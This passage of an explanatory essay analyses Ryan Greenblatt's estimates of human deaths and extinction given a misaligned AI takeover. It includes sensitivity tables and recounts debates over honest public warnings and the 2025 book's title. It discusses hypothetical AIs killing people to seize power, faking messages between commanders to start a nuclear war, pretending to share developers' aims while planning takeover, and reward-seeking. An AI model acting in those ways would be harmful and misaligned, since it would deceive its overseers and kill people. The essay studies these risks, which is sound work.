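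About half of the expected deaths in Greenblatt's forecast occur in takeovers that some people survive, compared with about an eighth in Levin's. If Greenblatt kept his average death toll of 51% but adopted Levin's split, his chance of extinction would rise from 25% to about 45%.

### Guesswork and overlap

Almost every number in this calculation is a judgement. Greenblatt did not derive the 85% or the 80% from data, and he gives no separate argument for making extinction 15 of the 25 percentage points for expansion. One reader of the notes said they never knew how seriously to take such percentages. Greenblatt regretted that the forum's editors had featured his notes rather than something better.

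The categories can also overlap. An AI that rebuilt people to suit its tastes might be acting on a hostile motive, or on a weak form of caring that failed to protect them. If every extinction from hostile motives would also have happened for one of the other reasons, the total would be 19% rather than 23%. This overlap affects the total less than most of the guesses do. Greenblatt's 25% is above both totals.

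He avoids another kind of double counting by estimating deaths from killing for power only for takeovers where expansion does not cause extinction. The killing would usually come first, so this reverses the order of events, but the arithmetic is still valid.

A harder problem is that the causes are probably connected. As Greenblatt notes, an AI with a strong motive to keep people alive would kill fewer of them while taking power. His 25% estimate for killing during the takeover therefore depends partly on what kinds of AI he expects to spare people later. Anyone who changes the 85% should probably change the 25% too.

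The final sum also assumes that extinction kills everyone alive at the time of the takeover. If AIs sometimes caused extinction only by preventing births, the average death toll would be lower than the formula gives.

### How Greenblatt's figures have changed

Greenblatt has given several estimates since 2023, when he commented on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*

| Estimate, given takeover | More than half die | More than 99% die | Everyone dies |
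|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 comment | | 50% | 33% |
| His reply to a question about it | | About a third | |
| Later edit to the comment | 40% | 20% | |
| 2025 notes | | | 25% |
| Comments on the 2025 notes | 35% from expansion alone | | About 25% for something "effectively like extinction" |

The 33% comes from his remark that two-thirds of the takeovers that kill more than 99% of people would kill everyone. He called these probabilities extremely rough. Asked why they were so high, he said that conflict could be that deadly and that AIs might not think about trade with distant civilisations until too late. He added that those civilisations might see no reason to favour the humans now alive.

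The edit lowered Greenblatt's estimates for mass death and extinction, but he also became less confident about one reason for optimism. He had originally thought a war between AIs and humanity was unlikely to kill more than 99% of people, and he changed this to "unclear".

The 2025 notes are more pessimistic than the edited comment, since the probability that everyone dies can't be higher than the probability that 99% of people die. Part of the difference may come from definitions. In 2023, Greenblatt did not count it as killing if an AI let everyone live a normal lifespan before civilisation ended, or if it froze people's brains and revived them later. The edited figures are compatible with an average death toll of about 30% to 70%, so they don't conflict with the later estimate of one half.

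In the comments on the notes, Greenblatt became less optimistic again, but he did not recalculate the total. If both new figures describe expansion and his other inputs stay the same, the average death toll rises from about 50% to 57%, and the chance of extinction from all causes rises to about 32%.

### Where the 85% comes from

The same comments partly explain the most important input. Greenblatt attributed perhaps 60% of the chance of a small motive to trade and 40% to AIs caring about people for their own sake. Elsewhere in the thread, alongside his 35% for AIs caring enough about people for their own sake, he gave a 75% chance that trade would give them a sufficient reason to keep people alive. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is

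1 − (0.65 × 0.25) ≈ 84%

This combined figure is very close to the 85% in the notes but probably too high. The 75% depends on the AIs caring about trade with distant beings and on nobody offering them more for some other outcome. If both conditions held 80% of the time, trade would provide a motive in 60% of takeovers, and the combined figure would fall to 74%. Expansion would then have about a 33% chance of killing a high fraction of people, close to Greenblatt's revised 35%.

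Greenblatt also agreed that the two motives, trade and kindness, are related. If humans would not, on reflection, rescue other humans in distant worlds, that would be evidence against both. His figures for kindness varied too. He told another reader that the chance of an AI being slightly kind in the necessary sense was roughly 50%, not 35%.

### What happens if AIs rarely have a motive

A reader on Redwood Research's site accepted the argument's structure but put the chance of even a small motive at no more than 10–15%. The reader gave 1% to preferences from training, 1% to trade with humans in other branches of reality, and 5–10% to trade with aliens, including aliens the AI had not yet met.

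Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs would have a motive to spare people at 85%. If the chance is instead 10–15%, and a motive is still enough 85% of the time, AIs would have a strong enough motive in only 8.5–13% of takeovers. The chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people would then rise from 25% to about 80%, allowing, as Greenblatt does, for AIs that don't expand quickly.

The next table changes one input at a time. It treats the causes as independent and assumes, as Greenblatt's notes do, that humans go extinct in 60% of the takeovers in which expansion kills a high fraction of people. With his own inputs, this method gives 22% for extinction, slightly below his rounded estimate of 25%.

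| Changed input | High death toll from expansion | Average share of people killed | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 50% | 22% |
| Small motive 10–15% likely | 79–82% | 80–82% | 52–54% |
| Kindness but no trade (35% likely) | 63% | 71% | 43% |
| Trade but no kindness (75% likely) | 33% | 55% | 27% |
| Small motive enough half as often | 57% | 68% | 40% |
| No killing for power | 25% | 34% | 18% |
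| Killing for power twice as deadly | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| No hostile motives | 25% | 47% | 19% |
| Hostile motives twice as likely | 25% | 54% | 26% |

Trade matters much more than kindness to Greenblatt's conclusion. With his other figures unchanged, the expected share of people who die is 71% if trade never saves anyone, compared with 55% if kindness never does. This is a weakness in the model, because the arguments for trade depend on aliens or simulators that nobody has observed. Another of Greenblatt's readers said their probability that trade would save people from something like death would be no higher than 1% if not for general uncertainty about such arguments.

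The row that halves how often a small motive is enough to keep people alive also reflects a real disagreement. One reader gave about a 50% chance that an AI which thought carefully about its goals would end up maximising whatever it wanted most. Such an AI would ignore a faint wish for people to live, though it might still spare them if someone offered it something in return.

The average death toll depends about as much on how many people are killed for power as on the chance of a motive. If killing for power goes from causing no deaths to killing half of humanity, the average rises from 34% to 67%. Greenblatt's uncertainty covers this whole range, since he thought such killing could leave almost no one dead or the majority of people dead.

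The same reader argued that an AI might start a nuclear war, perhaps by faking messages between human commanders, once it had enough robots and factories to rebuild. Greenblatt replied that a large nuclear war would probably kill fewer than a quarter of people, with under a billion dying in the initial exchange. The reader accepted that their information was out of date. If Greenblatt is right, even takeovers that begin with nuclear war would roughly fit his average of 25%, unless the AI went on killing afterwards.

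The probability of extinction depends much more on whether AI has even a small motive to spare humans than on how deadly killing for power would be. Doubling both the deaths from killing for power and its chance of causing extinction raises the total probability of extinction by only about four percentage points. If a small motive to spare humans is as unlikely as the sceptical reader suggests, the total rises by about 30 points.

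The increase could be much larger, because the 60% share is a guess. Greenblatt says AIs with no motive to spare people would kill everyone, so a shortage of motives should raise the chance of extinction by more than the table shows. Suppose expansion causes extinction whenever AIs want to expand quickly and have no motive to spare people, and never otherwise. With Greenblatt's 85%, the total chance of extinction is 21%, almost the same as before. With the reader's 10–15%, it is 79–83%, and the average death toll is 86–89%. The two assumptions therefore give similar results with Greenblatt's inputs but very different results with a sceptic's.

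A takeover would still be dangerous even if we were certain that AIs had a small motive to keep humans alive. Raising the probability of such a motive from 85% to 100% lowers the average death toll only from 50% to 44%, because the motive could still be too weak and small motives do little to prevent killing during the takeover.

### Multiplying by the chance of takeover

All these figures assume a takeover happens. In his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover by 2040 at "around 35 or 40%". Wildeford's categories imply about 10% by the end of the century. The table below multiplies 40% and 10% by Greenblatt's conclusions, and by the results in the table above that assume a small motive is only 10–15% likely.

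| Chance of takeover | Outcome | Greenblatt's 85% for a small motive | The reader's 10–15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Average share of people killed by takeover | 20% | About 32% |
| 40% | Extinction through takeover | 10% | About 21% |
| 10% | Average share of people killed by takeover | 5% | About 8% |
| 10% | Extinction through takeover | 2.5% | About 5% |

Raising the chance of takeover from 10% to 40% multiplies every figure by four, while changing the chance of a motive multiplies the average death toll by about 1.6 and the chance of extinction by about 2.1. Greenblatt already expects half of people to die if AI takes over, and puts the chance of extinction at 25%, so greater pessimism about what happens after a takeover could at most double the first figure and quadruple the second.

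A high chance of takeover does not imply a high chance of death. If AIs almost always spared people and seized power without bloodshed, a 40% chance of takeover could mean almost no deaths. An overall death figure of 5% could come from someone who thinks takeover is unlikely, or from someone who thinks it is 40% likely but expects it to kill only an eighth of humanity.

These products leave out deaths from AI that occur without a takeover. The 2040 deadline applies only to the takeover, so the 10% for extinction includes cases in which the last people die centuries later. The interview's host asked only about events that people would recognise as a takeover, a looser definition than the one in Greenblatt's notes.

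The multiplication also assumes that the AIs likely to take over by 2040 resemble those Greenblatt had in mind when he wrote the notes. Much of the interview concerned AIs that seize power because training has made them crave high scores. He also described AIs that pretend to share their developers' aims while planning to take over, and thought the real cause would probably be something the conversation had not covered. If AIs that crave high scores care less about people than the average AI in his model, a takeover by them would be deadlier than his 50% suggests, even if his estimate of the chance of takeover were right.

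## What the split means for public warnings and priorities

Someone who thinks AI takeover is very likely but expects most takeovers to leave survivors could honestly warn that AI will probably take over the world, but not that it will probably kill everyone. Since 2023, people who agree that a takeover would be a disaster have argued about whether public warnings blur this difference and whether the difference should affect what anyone does.

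### Shulman and Soares on honest warnings

The argument began in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* Christiano had put the chance that a takeover kills billions nearer to 50% than 99%. Soares replied that he hadn't thought much about people's fate after a takeover, because it mattered little to him compared with what humanity could do with the rest of the universe. One reader objected that Soares had switched from arguing that AI would kill everyone to arguing that the future would be bad even if it didn't.

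Shulman thought the switch raised a question of honesty. Most people, he wrote, care much more about whether AI will kill them, their families and their society than about who controls distant galaxies. Yudkowsky was telling podcast audiences that death was nearly certain, and many people understood Soares to agree. If the claim was false, it could frighten people who would otherwise worry less about AI. Shulman wanted Soares to make sure he hadn't drifted into the claim because it was persuasive, without checking it as carefully as he would an inconvenient one. He compared the claim to climate activists saying that missing the next emissions target would soon kill every human.

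Soares denied misleading anyone. He said his essay explained only why an AI that was completely indifferent to people would kill them, and he added a line at the top to make this clearer. He agreed that he shouldn't say humanity will die if he expected AI to confine people to the Solar System with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome was unlikely. He saw no need to mention stranger possibilities, such as aliens restoring the dead, since people who believe in an afterlife still warn their friends about lethal dangers. He also doubted that most people care mainly about themselves and their families. Many say they do, but he guessed they would change their minds on reflection.

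The afterlife comparison is a good reason to ignore stored brains that aliens might revive, because those people would still have died first. It doesn't answer Shulman's main point, that an AI might leave living people with a small share of its resources. Shulman added that the AI could do this without confining them or limiting their technology. Shulman and Soares therefore disagreed mostly about how likely ordinary survival is, and only partly about what "death" means. Soares's guess about what people would value on reflection doesn't help much either, since someone who came to care about distant galaxies would probably still want to know whether AI would kill her children.

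### What a stronger warning gains

Christiano made a more practical objection in another exchange with Soares. He argued that saying a takeover is 100% rather than 50% likely to kill people does little to strengthen the case for preventing one, and draws people who warn about AI into arguments where he thinks they look unreasonable. He thought it was easy to show that a takeover might well kill billions, and that giving up control of the world would be a grave decision even if nobody died.

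Soares answered that he rarely tried to persuade audiences of anything so extreme. In a half-hour talk to a new group, he usually aimed to convince them that an existential catastrophe within 20 years was more than 5% likely, without hiding that his own estimate was much higher. He was also considering a footnote explaining that "everyone dies" didn't rule out someone later simulating the dead.

Greenblatt thought it was reasonable for someone to say that a takeover will kill literally everyone if they believed this was more than 75% likely, though he doubted that Yudkowsky and Soares did. A staff member at their institute set a stricter standard, and would not speak so confidently if they saw even a 10% chance that people would keep a small future of their own. They thought that outcome was far less likely than 10%, but wanted the institute to change its message if it ever came to expect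 survivors, even if the new message was less striking.

By either standard, Greenblatt and Christiano couldn't honestly make the statement. Yudkowsky and Soares could if they are as confident as they sound, though Shulman's question about whether they had checked the claim carefully enough would still apply.

### Matolcsi's complaint

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi accused some people who warn about AI of hiding what they care about. Soares had objected to Matolcsi's simulation proposal partly because a successful civilisation would have better uses for its resources than giving them to AIs elsewhere in exchange for sparing people. Matolcsi replied that anyone who rejects the plan for this reason is refusing to make children safer because the resources might produce more happiness if used differently. He wrote that such people should admit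 they care mainly about humanity's cosmic potential, and stop talking about dead children if the children are an afterthought.

This complaint applies only to people who rely on that objection. Soares had other objections, including that there might be too few survivors to pay. Someone persuaded by those could care about children as much as Matolcsi does. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that rushing to build superintelligence would ruin hopes for the future and slaughter countless people alive today. The staff member at their institute thought losing the long-term future was morally worse, but found the thought of family and friends dying deeply upsetting.

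People's motives don't determine whether their forecasts are right. Someone who cares only about distant galaxies could still be correct that AI will kill everyone.

Matolcsi thought campaigners could still truthfully say that children have a relatively big chance of dying in an AI disaster, because AIs might kill many people while taking power. But he would emphasize the takeover itself more. People dislike the idea of AIs ruling over them, and the claim that AIs might do so is easier to defend than the claim that they will kill everyone.

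### The title of the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares used the strongest version of the claim as the title of their book. They explain in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that the title doesn't express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. The warning wouldn't be wrong just because a brilliant doctor might save the friend's life but leave them paralysed.

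The comparison justifies leaving out a remote chance of survival, but critics of the title deny that the chance is remote. Shouting "You'll die!" in an emergency would be forgivable even if the poison killed only half of the people who drank it, but a book has room to give the odds.

Several critics agreed that the danger was serious. Shlegeris (2025), in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, recommended the book to general readers and called its first two parts the best available introduction to the risk of misaligned AI. But he rejected its thesis, and complained that it switched between two claims:

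- Everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with methods like today's.
- Everyone would die if anyone ever built it.

Shlegeris was fairly sympathetic to the first claim. To get from that claim to the second, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that nothing important will change before superintelligence arrives. He expects researchers to have much more experience by then, including with weaker AIs that misbehave noticeably, and thinks this will give them many chances to reduce the risk. He would have supported a book arguing that humanity's survival is unclear and that people should demand that AI developers keep the probability of extinction extremely low.

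Some readers of the review replied that the possibility of a good outcome was no reason to go ahead. Shlegeris agreed that this possibility didn't refute the claim that AI might cause a catastrophe, but he thought it was a fair objection to a book that calls catastrophe almost guaranteed.

He mainly disagrees with the book about how likely takeover is. He discusses death given takeover only in a footnote, where he doubts that a misaligned superintelligence would necessarily kill everyone while taking power. A reader could accept the footnote and still think takeover is nearly certain.

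The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025), a review in an online magazine, objects to different steps in the book's argument. It calls the attempt to build superintelligence "ludicrously dangerous" and accepts that a superintelligence with its own long-term goals, and no particular wish for people to live, would end humanity. But the reviewer thinks the book barely defends two assumptions it needs: that nobody will soon be able to build a superintelligence without such goals, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. The reviewer therefore accepts more of the title's claim about death than Shlegeris does, but thinks it unlikely that anyone will succeed in building the kind of AI the book describes.

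The Argument also reports two of Yudkowsky's arguments about tactics. He says that if a plane has a 50–50 chance of crashing, people should ground it first and investigate afterwards. This is a good argument for stopping a dangerous project even if death isn't nearly certain. He also thinks a call to ban superintelligence would be more popular than a warning about the end of life on Earth followed by a request for voluntary audits. Christiano's concern about looking unreasonable suggests the opposite, but neither offers much evidence, and the reviewer didn't know who was right about public opinion. The reviewer suggested that a presidential candidate say no company has the right to hand humanity's future to AIs, which would be a reason to oppose a takeover even if everyone survived it.

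Greenblatt's notes on takeover deaths became part of the same debate. According to their subtitle on Redwood Research's site, large fractions of people will die but literal extinction "seems unlikely". The forum editor who featured the notes disagreed with them, but wanted to feature a different conclusion from the book's. Soares replied that he and Greenblatt agreed on the most important point, that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and at best leave people like animals in a zoo.

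Readers can easily lose track of a condition. One reader of the Redwood Research notes had to go back and check whether the 25% chance of extinction assumed a takeover, and asked Greenblatt to state the condition in the conclusion for people who skim. He agreed. The subtitle also leaves it out.

### "Violent misaligned AI takeover"

Greenblatt has said he prefers to talk about the chance of a "violent misaligned AI takeover", in which a substantial but unspecified number of people die or suffer harm. He used the phrase when questioning an OpenAI researcher who, as he understood it, gave about a one-in-a-million chance that misaligned AI would kill all humans by 2032. The researcher may have expected AI to be too weak by then, or too mildly misaligned to take over, or he may have thought a takeover was plausible but would leave survivors. Asking him about violent takeover would show whether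 his estimate was so low only because he expected some people to survive.

The phrase is easier to defend than "everyone dies", but it leaves out takeovers that kill no one, which Greenblatt also considers very bad. It also doesn't distinguish thousands of deaths from billions. A forecaster who used it would still need to give separate figures for takeover and for deaths.

### When the split should change a decision

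Greenblatt argues in the Redwood Research notes that people with typical views shouldn't change their actions much if the chance of extinction given takeover rose from 10% to 90%, or if the expected share of people killed rose from 25% to 90%. Even if everyone survived a takeover, people would lose control of the world, and the long-term future would probably be much worse.

The risk of takeover may also be too high whichever figure is right. Suppose a society will accept at most a 0.1% chance of extinction from takeover. If takeover is 10% likely, the chance of extinction is 1% on the lower figure and 9% on the higher one, so the society should act either way. Its decision would depend on the figure only if developers had already reduced the chance of takeover to between about 0.11% and 1%.

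The split matters more to someone concerned mainly with people alive today. One of Greenblatt's readers pointed out that everyone now alive will die anyway without enormous advances in medicine or mind uploading. Delaying AI could delay those advances. Suppose a one-year pause in AI would lower the chance of takeover by two percentage points but delay cures that could have saved 60 million people, about as many as die each year. These numbers are invented, and the table assumes a population of eight billion.

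| Average share of people a takeover kills | Lives the pause saves by preventing takeover | Lives lost by delaying cures | Net effect of the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40 million | 60 million | 20 million more deaths |
| 50% | 80 million | 60 million | 20 million fewer deaths |
| 90% | 144 million | 60 million | 84 million fewer deaths |

Someone who counts only these lives should oppose the pause if takeovers kill a quarter of people on average and support it if they kill half. Someone who thinks takeover would ruin the long-term future whether or not people survived would support the pause in all three cases.

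The split can also affect the choice between preventing takeover and making it less deadly. Suppose takeover is 20% likely. A government can pay either for safety work that lowers this to 19%, or for pandemic defences that reduce the average share of humanity killed in a takeover by three percentage points. The defences would save 0.20 × 0.03 × 8 billion = 48 million lives on average. The safety work would save 40 million if takeovers kill half of humanity on average, and 72 million if they kill 90%. A government that counted only lives would choose the defences in the first case and the safety work in the second. If it mainly wanted to keep people in control, it would choose the safety work in both cases.

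Priorities also depend on what would cause the deaths. Pandemic defences could save people while AIs were taking power, but not from industry that later made Earth unlivable. Preventing deaths from that industry would mean giving AIs a reason to spare people, perhaps by training them to care slightly or by promising them payment. These measures could save relatively few people if Greenblatt is right that AIs would probably have such a reason anyway, but many more if his critics are right that such reasons would be rare.

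During a takeover, people might have to decide whether to keep fighting. A nuclear strike on the AI's data centres might seem worthwhile if they were sure that defeat meant extinction, but it could kill far more people than it saved if most people would survive a surrender.
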